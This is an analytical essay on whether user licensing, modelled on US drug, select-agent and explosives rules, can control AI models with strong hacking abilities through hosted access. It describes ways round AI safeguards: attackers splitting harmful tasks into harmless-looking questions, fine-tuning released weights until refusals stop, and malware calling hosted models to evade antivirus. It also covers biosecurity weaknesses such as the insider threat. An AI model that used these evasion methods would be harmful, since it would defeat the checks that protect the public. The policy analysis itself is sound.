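# Hosted model access as custody: where licensing users works for AI models and where it does not

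## What do hosted access, released weights and custody mean?

User licensing means that only approved people or organisations may obtain or use something. States license the users of certain drugs, pathogens and munitions. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began running similar private schemes, which reserve some of their models' hacking abilities for customers they have vetted.

Licences for physical goods work largely because someone has custody of the goods, meaning control of the goods themselves, so that others can use them only with the holder's permission. A pharmacist, for example, keeps morphine in a locked cupboard and can refuse to open it. An AI developer that keeps a model on its own servers and sells remote use of it also seems to have custody. It is less clear whether it has the kind that licensing needs, because each sale gives the customer the model's answers and a thief can copy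 the model file without removing it.

### Weights, and two ways of using them

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Training adjusts the weights over many examples so that the model makes fewer mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are stored in computer files, which can be copied like any other files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the training data or the developer's help.

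Inference means running a trained model. According to the software company Red Hat, it requires the model's weights, a program that manages incoming requests, and specialised chips. With a hosted model, all three are in data centres that the developer or its cloud partners control. Customers use the model through a chat app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers.

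With hosted access, customers use a model while its weights stay in the data centre. For example, a customer who wants a program checked for security flaws uses software that sends the developer's server the code, an instruction and a key that identifies the account. The server checks the key, and a filter may block the request if it looks harmful. The model then processes the whole prompt and produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, as IBM's *What is LLM inference?* explains, and the chips calculate with the weights at every step. Another filter may check the answer before it goes back to the customer. Bengio and colleagues use "hosted access" only for use through an app and list API access separately, but one term is enough for questions of custody because the weights stay in the data centre in both cases.

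Released weights, also called open weights, are weights that a developer has published for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall the files, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that such models come with "no undo button". Users run the model on a private or rented machine, so the developer has no access key to check and no usage log to read, and users decide whether to keep any filters. They can also train the model further, for instance until it stops refusing harmful requests.

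Most published weights come with a licence in the copyright sense, a set of terms that the downloader is supposed to follow. User licensing is stricter, because a state or a company must approve a person before that person gets access.

### Why it matters who is asking

A vulnerability is a software mistake that lets an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take it over. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to make a system do what its owner did not allow. The research group Epoch AI treats finding vulnerabilities and building exploits as separate abilities, and points out that an attacker needs both.

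Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and did not release to the public, has both. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. Anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could use the flaw to crash it. The model also found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and chained them together so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this skill at combining flaws into complete attacks was what concerned Anthropic most in its internal testing.

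Anthropic reported these flaws, and the software's maintainers have patched them. Attackers with the same output would have used it to break into systems. For many flaws that still lacked a fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that can later prove a document existed without revealing its contents. This precaution makes sense because, until a flaw is fixed, its description is as useful to attackers as to the people repairing it. Fixes can take a long time. Anthropic has since reported that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching the large numbers of flaws that such models find, and that many of its partners also use the model to write patches.

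Defenders also have legitimate uses for attack skills, such as penetration tests, which are practice break-ins on their own systems. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders "differential access" to AI, uses automated penetration testing as its example of overlap, because it shows defenders and attackers the same weak points. A developer that removed this ability from its model would take it away from both groups.

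Defenders' and attackers' requests overlap only partly. OpenAI trains its models to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials, which few defenders need. Requests like "find vulnerabilities in my code" are harder to judge, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this one as an example where the wording alone doesn't show whether the intent is malicious. The code may belong to the person asking, or to a company that person plans to rob.

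Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues more generally that whether such a request is harmful depends on who makes it and why. A filter that sees only the conversation has to rely on what the user chooses to write. Attackers can invent a legitimate-sounding purpose, or split a plainly harmful task into questions that each look harmless. Wybitul proposes collecting information that is harder to fake, such as an identity check, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate, and giving sensitive categories of answer only to users with the right credentials. The proposal has no experiment behind it. A certificate also establishes who someone is but is weaker evidence of what they intend, a limit that no experiment would remove and that every licensing system for dangerous goods shares.

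### Five things custody makes possible

A licence does nothing by itself. It works through what the holder of the goods can do, and through what an inspector can do because the goods have a known holder. Custody lets a licensing authority do five things:

1. Keep the unapproved out. The holder checks for approval before handing anything over, and refuses if there is none.
2. Account for every unit. The holder records what came in, what went out and who took it, so that a shortfall shows at the next count.
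3. Watch use. The holder or an inspector can see what approved users do with the thing.
4. Withdraw permission and recover the thing. The authority cancels a licence and takes back whatever the former licensee still has.
5. Detect possession outside the licence. Anyone who has the goods without approval is already breaking the rule, so the authority can act before any harm follows.

Physical custody works better for some items on the list than others. A pharmacist can count every morphine tablet but has little idea who swallows them. Hosting a model looks almost like the reverse, because every request runs on machines that the developer or a cloud partner controls, so hosting ought to be best at monitoring use.

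Accounting is the awkward part of custody, because a model has no natural unit to count. Developers do meter use. After an initial period of free credits, for example, Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Metering gives a good count of what each account consumed, but it doesn't track copies of the weights, and a thief who copied them would leave the originals in place.

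A provider can withdraw hosted access quickly. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malware that uses a hosted AI service while running to generate code that gets past antivirus software. That function fails once the provider suspends the attacker's account. An attacker could avoid this by packing a model inside the malware, though at the end of 2025 models were too large for that to be practical. The provider could recover only the model's answers from a customer, because the customer never had the model itself.

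An inspector can find a vial or a rifle held outside the licence. Model weights on a private disk are much harder to notice, and a borrowed password is even harder.

### Where the idea comes from

The argument that remote access keeps control with the developer goes back to Toby Shevlane's 2022 paper "Structured access". Shevlane proposed that developers let people use a model remotely, while restricting what they may do with it and preventing them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. This was a middle course between publishing the model, which lets outsiders study and use it but gives up any say over what they do with it, and sharing nothing, which prevents misuse but also keeps outsiders from benefiting from the model or checking its safety.

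The working example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that researchers and companies used through an API. Shevlane writes in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for the research organisation GovAI, that researchers studied copies that "remain in [OpenAI's] possession". Companies needed OpenAI's approval to build GPT-3 into their products. OpenAI's rules excluded some applications, such as targeted political advertising, and the company could monitor use and cut off customers who broke the rules.

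Shevlane also cited the Collingridge dilemma as a reason for wanting the power to withdraw access. This is the theory that by the time anyone can see a technology's effects on society, it is too late to reverse them. A developer that still holds its model can withdraw or narrow access when it learns of harm.

Of the five functions, Shevlane's proposal covers keeping people out, watching them and withdrawing permission. It offers no way to count copies or find a model in the wrong hands. It also wasn't mainly a scheme for licensing people. The rules Shevlane cites concern applications, and the special logins the summary suggests are for giving academics a deeper view of the model. The proposal does include an early version of the licensing idea, suggesting that a neutral third party or a government might one day decide which uses to allow while the company kept custody. The evidence was thin,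 since it came from one company's experience with one model, and Shevlane left open how much of a model's inner workings a developer can show researchers before an attacker can steal the model.

### The thesis

This leads to the claim under test, that user licensing can apply to hosted access but not to released weights. Whoever hosts a model controls access to it and can ask users for a licence. With released weights, users already have the files on their own disks and can run the model without anyone checking for a licence.

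That a licence can attach to a model does not mean licensing will keep hacking abilities away from attackers. *Asymmetry by Design*, which favours restricted access for the most dangerous abilities, concedes that adversaries may turn to open models just behind the best closed ones, steal an advanced model, or build their own. When OpenAI launched its vetting scheme in February 2026, it expected widely available models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, to arrive soon. Even if a licence worked perfectly on one model, a near equivalent could be free to download.

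The best argument against the hosted half of the thesis is that the developer keeps the weights but releases the answers. An exploit is text, so once a customer has it, it has left the developer's custody as completely as a downloaded model would have, and the customer can pass it on to anyone. Answers in bulk may release even more, because another developer can train a model to imitate them. Bengio and colleagues note that this technique, distillation, can spread advanced abilities even from closed models. If the answers carry most of the danger, keeping the weights protects the wrong thing. The reply is that an exploit works only until somebody patches the flaw, whereas the model can keep producing new ones, so holding the model still matters a good deal. How much it matters depends on how many answers get out and who receives them.

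The best argument against the other half is that released weights still need hardware to run on. The largest models need more specialised chips than most people own, so many users will rent them. The cloud company that rents out the chips has custody of them, so it could ask users for a licence even though the developer no longer can. Websites that host the weights can also control access, but less effectively. Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from these sites is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but that motivated ones can still find copies. They also warn that attackers with capable open-weight models can move their work entirely offline, where no provider oversees it. Licence checks by cloud companies therefore work only for models too big to run on hardware that an attacker owns or can buy.

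## What do licences for drugs, pathogens and munitions control?

The five functions of custody come from the control of physical goods, and the US has long controlled addictive drugs, dangerous pathogens and munitions. Custody suits drugs and explosives best, because their holders can count the stock, lock it up and report what goes missing. It suits living pathogens less well because they multiply, so regulators rely more on controlling who can get near them. Arms export rules control the transfer of weapons and military know-how to foreigners, and apply much less to what Americans keep within the country.

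### Controlled substances

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin, and Schedule II is for medicines with a high risk of abuse, such as morphine and oxycodone. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) runs the system and is mainly concerned with diversion, the passing of a controlled item from an approved holder to someone who is not approved.

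The US begins controlling drugs such as morphine before they are made. Each year the DEA decides how much of each Schedule I and II substance US manufacturers may produce, and gives each manufacturer a share. For five opioids, including oxycodone and fentanyl, a 2018 law also requires the DEA to estimate how much is diverted from legal channels and reduce the quotas accordingly.

Every business that then handles the drug needs a registration. Federal law requires manufacturers and distributors to register every year. Pharmacies, doctors and others who dispense drugs register for one to three years at a time. DEA rules require manufacturers and wholesalers to keep the most tightly controlled drugs in a safe or vault. A pharmacy can keep them in a locked cabinet or scatter them among its ordinary stock to make it harder for a thief to find them all.

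The U.S. Code's *Records and reports of registrants* requires each registered business to make a complete record of its stock when it starts trading and every two years after that. Between counts, *General requirements for continuing records*, in the government's online text of federal regulations (the eCFR), requires the business to record everything it receives, sells or disposes of. The business can use these records to work out how many tablets it should have, but the regulation doesn't require it to keep a running total, known as a perpetual inventory. A pharmacy that keeps only the required records could therefore take up to two years to notice a theft. Once it discovers a theft or a significant loss, it has one business day to notify the DEA in writing.

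If a business breaks the rules, the DEA can suspend or revoke its registration and seal or seize its stock. *21 U.S.C. § 822* lets patients possess a drug for their own treatment without registering, and makes similar exceptions for delivery companies and employees of registered businesses. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties for simple possession*, anyone else commits a crime by knowingly possessing a controlled substance that did not come from a practitioner or through a valid prescription.

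These records have not prevented large-scale diversion. DEA sales data that *The Washington Post* published in 2019, which registered companies had reported to the agency, show that drug companies distributed 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in the United States from 2006 to 2012. Some went through clinics where registered doctors prescribed opioids to almost anyone who paid, and others were diverted after they reached patients. In the federal government's 2019 survey of drug use, about half of the people who had misused prescription painkillers in the past year had got the most recent ones from a friend or relative. A pharmacy's stock count would not reveal either kind of diversion, because the pharmacy had sold the pills legally and its records matched its stock.

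### Select agents

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the federal government lists because they could severely threaten the health of people, animals or plants. The list includes Ebola virus, the smallpox virus, the anthrax bacterium and the toxin ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture regulate them jointly.

A laboratory must register before working with Ebola virus. According to the eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, a certificate of registration covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities, for at most three years. Each person with access also needs individual approval, which follows an FBI check of criminal, immigration and other records. "Access" includes the ability to gain possession, so a cleaner who could open the freezer must either be approved or be continuously escorted by someone who is.

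Inside the laboratory, freezers and cabinets stay locked. The laboratory records who enters and when, and who takes material out of storage. Approved staff may not share keycards or passwords. The most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, must also be kept behind at least three barriers. If guards or police would take more than 15 minutes to respond, the barriers must delay an intruder until they arrive.

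The government must approve nearly every transfer in advance, and the recipient must already hold a registration for that agent. The recipient must confirm delivery within two business days, or report the package if it is more than 48 hours late. Laboratories must report a theft or loss immediately, and inspectors may arrive without notice. When the government revokes a registration, the laboratory must stop all use at once, secure the material and follow disposal instructions. Under 18 U.S.C. 175b, possession without registration carries up to five years in prison. People in certain barred categories, such as those with serious criminal convictions, face up to ten.

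At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people with approved access. It carried out 196 inspections and approved 231 transfers that year. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses, where a loss means any failure to account for material. One laboratory found its missing material. The other eight losses were record-keeping errors, such as using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. There were also 273 reports of releases, most involving possible exposure of laboratory workers, and none caused illness. The figures for 2018 were similar, with no thefts, eight losses and 193 releases, according to a federal document published by the campaign group Judicial Watch (2022). The FBI found no link to crime in any of the 2018 losses.

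Of the 273 releases in 2024, 190 came from laboratories outside the registration system. A hospital laboratory may handle a patient's sample on an open bench and learn only later that it contains a select agent. The laboratory must then report what it found and, as a rule, destroy the material or transfer it to a registered laboratory within seven days. Drug regulators rarely have this problem, since laboratories do not usually find morphine by accident in a patient's sample.

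### Explosives and arms exports

Two separate bodies of law cover munitions. Within the United States, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) licenses businesses that make, import or sell explosives. Since 2003, people who only buy and use explosives have generally needed a permit too. For example, a farmer who blasts tree stumps can get a limited permit that allows up to six purchases a year within their home state. This is closer to user licensing than the drug system is, because the person who will use the explosives needs approval.

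ATF's rules for explosives (27 CFR part 555) resemble the drug rules. The agency runs background checks on managers and on employees who handle explosives. Holders must keep explosives in locked stores called magazines and record each day what goes in and out. At least every seven days, they must check each magazine for signs of a break-in or unauthorised removal, though they need not do a full count. They must report a theft or loss within 24 hours of discovering it. Manufacturers must mark explosives with the place and date of manufacture so that investigators can trace any they recover.

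The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), in parts 120 to 130 of title 22, govern US arms exports. The State Department keeps a list of weapons, military equipment and related technical information. American manufacturers of listed items must register even if they never sell abroad. An exporter generally needs a licence to send a listed item out of the country, and a foreign buyer needs US permission before passing it on.

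These rules control transfer much more than domestic possession. An American may buy and keep certain military-grade night-vision goggles without an export licence, but needs one to send them abroad. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export under the separate rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Those rules generally exempt published software. Export law therefore covers some things that can be copied, including encryption software, but offers little control once a copy is public.

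### The regimes side by side

The table shows how far each regime performs the five functions of custody. Munitions have two columns because explosives licences and arms export rules serve very different purposes.

| Function | Controlled substances | Select agents | Explosives | Arms exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the unapproved out | Registration for businesses and doctors; prescriptions for patients | Registration for laboratories; individual approval for staff | Licence to make for sale, import or deal; permit to buy | Licence to export; none to hold at home |
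| Account for every unit | Quotas, records of sales and a count every two years | Reliable for toxins, poor for living organisms | Daily records and weekly checks of magazines | Manufacturers' and exporters' records |
| Watch use | Little after the sale to a patient | Entry logs and surprise inspections | Inspections of stores and records | Occasional checks on foreign buyers |
| Withdraw permission and recover the thing | DEA can revoke, then seal or seize stock | Work stops at once and the government directs disposal | ATF can revoke, and seize explosives involved in a violation | Easy before shipment, hard afterwards |
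| Detect possession outside the licence | Possession is a crime, with exceptions for patients and others | Possession is a crime, but a hidden culture is hard to find | Possession is a crime for barred people and for stolen stock | Mostly does not apply |

None of the regimes does all five things well. Select agents, for example, have the strictest rules on access but the least useful counts.

### Four helpful physical facts

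These regimes succeed in large part because four features of goods like tablets and dynamite make them easier to regulate.

A licensed physical item is in only one place at a time, so an inspector who finds a box of morphine in a pharmacy's safe knows that the same box is not in a dealer's car.

Using a drug or an explosive destroys it. A patient who takes a tablet cannot take it again or pass it on. Diverted supplies therefore run out, so the buyer has to go back to a supplier, which gives the police another chance to notice.

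**It is hard to make.** Licensing a supplier is most useful when customers cannot get the product elsewhere. This fact holds less well than the others, even for drugs and explosives. Criminal laboratories make illicit fentanyl outside the licensed system, and the 1995 Oklahoma City bomb, which killed 168 people, consisted largely of farm fertiliser. One response is to regulate ingredients, as the drug law does by also requiring sellers of certain chemicals to register.

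**Theft leaves a gap.** When someone steals ten tablets, the next count comes up ten short, unless the thief has also altered the records.

Pathogens lack most of these advantages. *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, explains that a thief needs only a minuscule amount from one vial to start a new culture and can grow large volumes within hours or a day. The vial stays in place, so counting vials doesn't reveal the theft. The Council concluded that counting vials of living organisms gives a false sense of security, and that the government should stop requiring it except when material moves between laboratories. It recommended recording which organisms a laboratory has, where they are, who can access them, and when. It saw no reason to stop measuring toxins, because they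 don't multiply.

The official figures show that no laboratory reported a theft in 2018 or 2024, but a laboratory would not have noticed a careful thief. The figures are therefore better evidence that laboratories look after their vials than that nobody has taken a few cells.

The Council compared pathogens with nuclear material, which is much easier to control because it is difficult and costly to produce, it does not multiply, and instruments can often detect it from a distance. Even so, industrial processing leaves some nuclear material unaccounted for. Pathogens are cheap to grow, occur in nature and give off no signal that instruments can detect from a distance.

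Model weights resemble pathogens in that a thief can copy them without anything going missing, and using them does not use them up. They resemble nuclear material in that a leading model is very expensive to develop and cannot be collected from nature, as anthrax can be from soil. The useful precedent these regimes offer AI developers is therefore the Council's advice on pathogens, to put less effort into counting and more into controlling access.

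### Do the regimes rest on possession?

The federal rules for select agents are largely rules about possession, under which the state approves some holders and punishes the rest, but only because Congress changed the law. Until 2002 the rules covered laboratories that sent or received listed agents. A laboratory that simply kept an old culture in its freezer did not have to register, so the government had no full list of who held what. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress extended control to possession and use. The resulting regulations, in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002), included registration, security checks, record-keeping and inspections. Congress evidently decided that controlling transfers was not enough for something that a holder could multiply in private.

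Possession matters less in drug control than the criminal offence suggests. Millions of patients lawfully hold controlled drugs without registering, and federal prosecutors concentrate on suppliers. For fiscal year 2026, TRAC, a research centre that compiles federal court and enforcement data, lists 46 prosecutions for simple possession (*Penalties for simple possession*) and 8,448 under the section on making, distributing, or possessing drugs with intent to distribute them (*Prohibited acts A*). These figures are a fair guide to federal priorities, but they exaggerate the difference, because state prosecutors bring most simple possession cases and the supply section also covers some kinds of possession.

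Under explosives law, buying or transporting explosives without a permit is generally an offence for anyone, but merely having them is an offence mainly for people in barred groups, such as those with felony convictions, or for people who know or have reason to believe that the explosives are stolen. Arms export controls apply to transfers and mostly do not cover domestic possession.

So the claim is too strong as a general rule. The drug, pathogen and explosives regimes all have known holders who must check the next person before handing anything over. The possession offence supports those checks by letting police arrest someone who has evaded them before that person does any harm. The offence is most important where a holder can make more of the material in private.

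Licences can control transfers as well as possession, as export rules and the pre-2002 select-agent rules show. This helps the case for licensing users of hosted models, because an AI developer's customers never possess the model. But the older select-agent rules also show the risk of monitoring only transfers, since stocks that nobody transfers go undetected.

### The licensed insider

Vetting people before giving them access does little to stop misuse by someone already approved. The best-known case is the anthrax letters of September and October 2001, when someone posted envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

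FBI scientists found unusual genetic variants in the spores from the letters and compared them with samples from laboratories that held the same strain. This led investigators to a flask at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines, was in charge of the flask and had helped the FBI analyse material from the attacks. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone, but no court tested that conclusion. A National Research Council committee reviewed the science in 2011 and found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

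If the Justice Department was right, the attacker had a legitimate job that required both access to the spores and the skill to handle them, and did not break into the laboratory or use a false identity. Registration and background checks like those Congress introduced afterwards might not have helped, because they are meant to exclude people who have no right to be there or have something disqualifying on record.

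Current checks have the same limitation. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and barred 18 people. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions, and the other five cases involved drug use, a pending criminal charge or a past legal ruling about mental health. These are all facts about a person's record, so a scientist with a clean record and a plan to misuse the material would pass.

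One proposed answer is the two-person rule, under which nobody handles dangerous material unobserved. The National Research Council considered it in 2009 and was doubtful. Laboratory work involves small movements that are hard to interpret, and even a careful observer might miss the theft of a minute amount. The directors of the major US maximum-containment laboratories thought the rule could make work less safe, partly because an extra person can distract the one doing the work. They preferred video monitoring, but a Defense Department advisory board found that neither method was effective as laboratories then practised it. The Council supported having a second person in contact where a risk assessment showed a need for it, mainly so that someone could help after an accident.

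The current rules for Tier 1 agents are meant to detect changes in a person as well as problems already on record. The eCFR text requires laboratories to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep monitoring them afterwards. Staff must report incidents or conditions, in themselves or in colleagues, that could affect safe access, and they attend yearly briefings on insider threats. This is a sensible response to the Ivins case, but it depends on colleagues noticing problems and reporting them. We can't tell from the program's annual figures whether it would stop a similar attack.

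Licensed insiders have abused the drug system too, including registered doctors who prescribed opioids for cash. A doctor has to write many prescriptions to do large-scale harm, and each one leaves a record, whereas a microbiologist needs to remove a few cells of a pathogen only once. The more harm a single undetected act can do, the less a licensing system can rely on patterns of behaviour to catch the culprit.

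### Pathogens from published sequences

DNA synthesis creates a different problem, because it lets people obtain some pathogens without taking them from anyone. Scientists can write a virus's genome as a string of letters, and public databases hold the genomes of many dangerous viruses. Commercial suppliers make DNA to order from such strings, and a laboratory with the right skills can sometimes turn that DNA into live virus.

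Scientists have several times made a virus from its genetic sequence, without needing a sample of the live virus. In 2002 a group at Stony Brook University in New York announced that it had made infectious poliovirus from a published sequence and mail-order DNA. In 2005 government scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, using sequences that other researchers had recovered from victims' preserved tissue. In 2018 a Canadian team described how it had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially ordered DNA fragments.

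The select-agent rules treat certain genetic material as if it were the organism. Under the eCFR text, they cover nucleic acids (DNA or RNA) that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and some that encode a listed toxin. They also list the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus by name and cover genetically modified versions of listed agents. If someone restores the virulence of a weakened strain that the government has exempted, the rules apply to it again. A few experiments need specific approval in advance, including those that add virulence by combining the original SARS virus with the virus that causes COVID-19.

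Under the provision on genetic material, the genome of eastern equine encephalitis virus, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause deadly brain infections, counts as a select agent because it can start an infection by itself. Laboratories need permission to transfer the genome, as they do for the live virus. In 2024, they reported identifying it to the CDC more often than any other item, in 338 of 1,391 notifications.

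The rules on pathogens and toxins control molecules, but not the sequence information in databases. Anyone may read a sequence, copy it or send it abroad, and no registered holder can refuse. The rules also generally exclude material that cannot yet produce a virus or an active toxin, so they take effect only after someone has made most of what they need.

The most useful remaining checkpoint is the company that makes the DNA. Since 2010 the US government has advised suppliers to compare orders with the sequences of dangerous agents and to check who the customer is. A supplier that does this can refuse a suspicious order, as a pharmacist can refuse a forged prescription. This restores a form of custody, though the supplier holds the means of production rather than the pathogen. Screening works only if nearly all suppliers take part, and it becomes less effective as laboratories buy machines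 to make their own DNA.

The skill needed to turn a sequence into a working virus also provides some protection. The work takes a suitable laboratory and experienced people, and it is harder for some viruses than for others. As long as that remains true, locking up existing samples is worthwhile, because stealing a virus may be easier than making one. Released model weights offer less protection of this kind, because the file is already the finished model.

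## Does serving a model only through an API recreate custody?

Serving a model only through an API gives the developer custody of the model. In some respects this is better custody than a pharmacist has of morphine, because the developer can check each request before the model answers it. But the developer cannot control what customers do with the answers, which they can copy and pass on.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now offer their models' hacking abilities on these terms to customers they have vetted. Each company changed its rules during 2026, mostly to admit more customers and to sort them into finer categories.

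### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic first gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations it had chosen, under Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and most of the others built or maintained critical software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them. By then the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video component used in many other programs. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it.

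In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. It chose them mainly for the damage an attack on their software could do. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to eventually need the most advanced cyber tools, which is too many for any company to pick by hand.

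Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a scheme that relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. It combined the two on 6 October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's publicly available models block most cyber work, and that approved customers face fewer blocks, depending on their tier. The table gives the main terms from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December.

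| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
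| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. It also bans physical damage, so a customer permitted to test a power grid may not use Claude to damage one.

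The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. But existing Glasswing members move into this tier, and according to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, they need no new approval for current models. The joint review therefore applies mainly to new applicants.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI offered access more widely. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that relied on identity checks. In April it added tiers and reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions, for the highest. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's position at the time that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release widely. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, and in August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals can apply for Blue,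 which covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Only organisations can apply for Red, which covers advanced work such as developing exploits.

Compliance rates differ widely between the tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with advanced requests in tests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, complied with 1.5% of them under its standard safeguards and 2.0% for Blue customers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers could use, complied with 95%.

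These figures measure how often the models comply, not how skilled they are. The specialised model did better at turning known flaws into working exploits, but the general model did better in the standard setting of a harder test, which was to build a full exploit against the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Much of the ability is therefore already in a model the public can use, and Red approval mostly removes the refusals.

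Anyone can pay to use Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which the company described in October as its most capable cyber model yet, but filters block most security work until Anthropic approves the customer. Such a scheme depends on hosting, because users can't remove filters that run on the developer's servers.

OpenAI has tightened its access requirements as its models have improved. Blue customers get fewer refusals from older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI says the standard safeguards still apply to them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, where reduced refusals require Red. GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, requires a further approval on top of Red, and customers must send their requests from an agreed list of internet addresses. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox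 browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Google runs an equivalent called the Fairwind Program. It launched in September with more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Under the program's terms, Google runs background checks on organisations that apply. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must track how employees use it, and may not share or resell it (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*). At the start of October, Google gave a group of these partners Gemini 4 Argon without its usual cyber guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

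### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a penetration-testing firm with six testers wants Anthropic's Red Team Access. Almost every step of the process in Anthropic's guidance has a counterpart in the rules for drugs and pathogens.

An administrator of the firm's paid account first applies online, with proof of identity and the firm's legal name, address and business registration number. Approval covers only that account, even if the firm has others. Similarly, a pathogen laboratory's certificate covers only one physical location.

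Next the firm has to show that it really does this work. A well-known firm can point to an industry accreditation, or to a recent credit in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof must meet four conditions:

- It registered as a business at least a year ago.
- It has public information about its testing services.
- At least two of its testers hold certificates in offensive security.
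- It can produce a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

The equivalent for doctors who want to prescribe controlled drugs is a state medical licence, which the DEA requires before it will register them. A state board can take that licence away for misconduct. The testers' certificates are mainly evidence of skill, and a skilled tester may still be dishonest.

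The firm must also attest that it controls its testers' devices, restricts outgoing network connections, carries out background checks, and uses a login method that a fake website can't capture. These controls serve the same purpose as the pharmacy's locked cabinet and the laboratory's barriers. But the firm itself vouches for them and arranges the background checks, whereas in a pathogen laboratory the FBI checks each person's records and government inspectors may arrive without notice.

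An API key works like a password, so anyone who copies it can use the account. The attestation for Red Team Access requires the firm to replace its keys at least every seven days, but the setup instructions for Anthropic's developer console require keys to be turned off altogether. Anthropic recommends that customers switch to Workload Identity Federation, in which a customer's software proves its identity and receives a credential that soon expires. Defense customers can use seven-day keys until 15 December 2026, when they must give them up too. Laboratories have a similar concern about keycards, which approved staff may not share.

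Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. Firms that qualify for Defense Access get it while they wait. A rejected firm can reapply after seven days.

After approval, the firm's administrator must still assign the access to a separate workspace and add the testers before they can use it. Only members of the team named in the application may join, and each account administrator counts toward the limit of 75 people. If the firm exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. The firm can add a colleague from the same team without asking Anthropic. A laboratory also keeps a list of people with access, but the government must clear each new person before they start.

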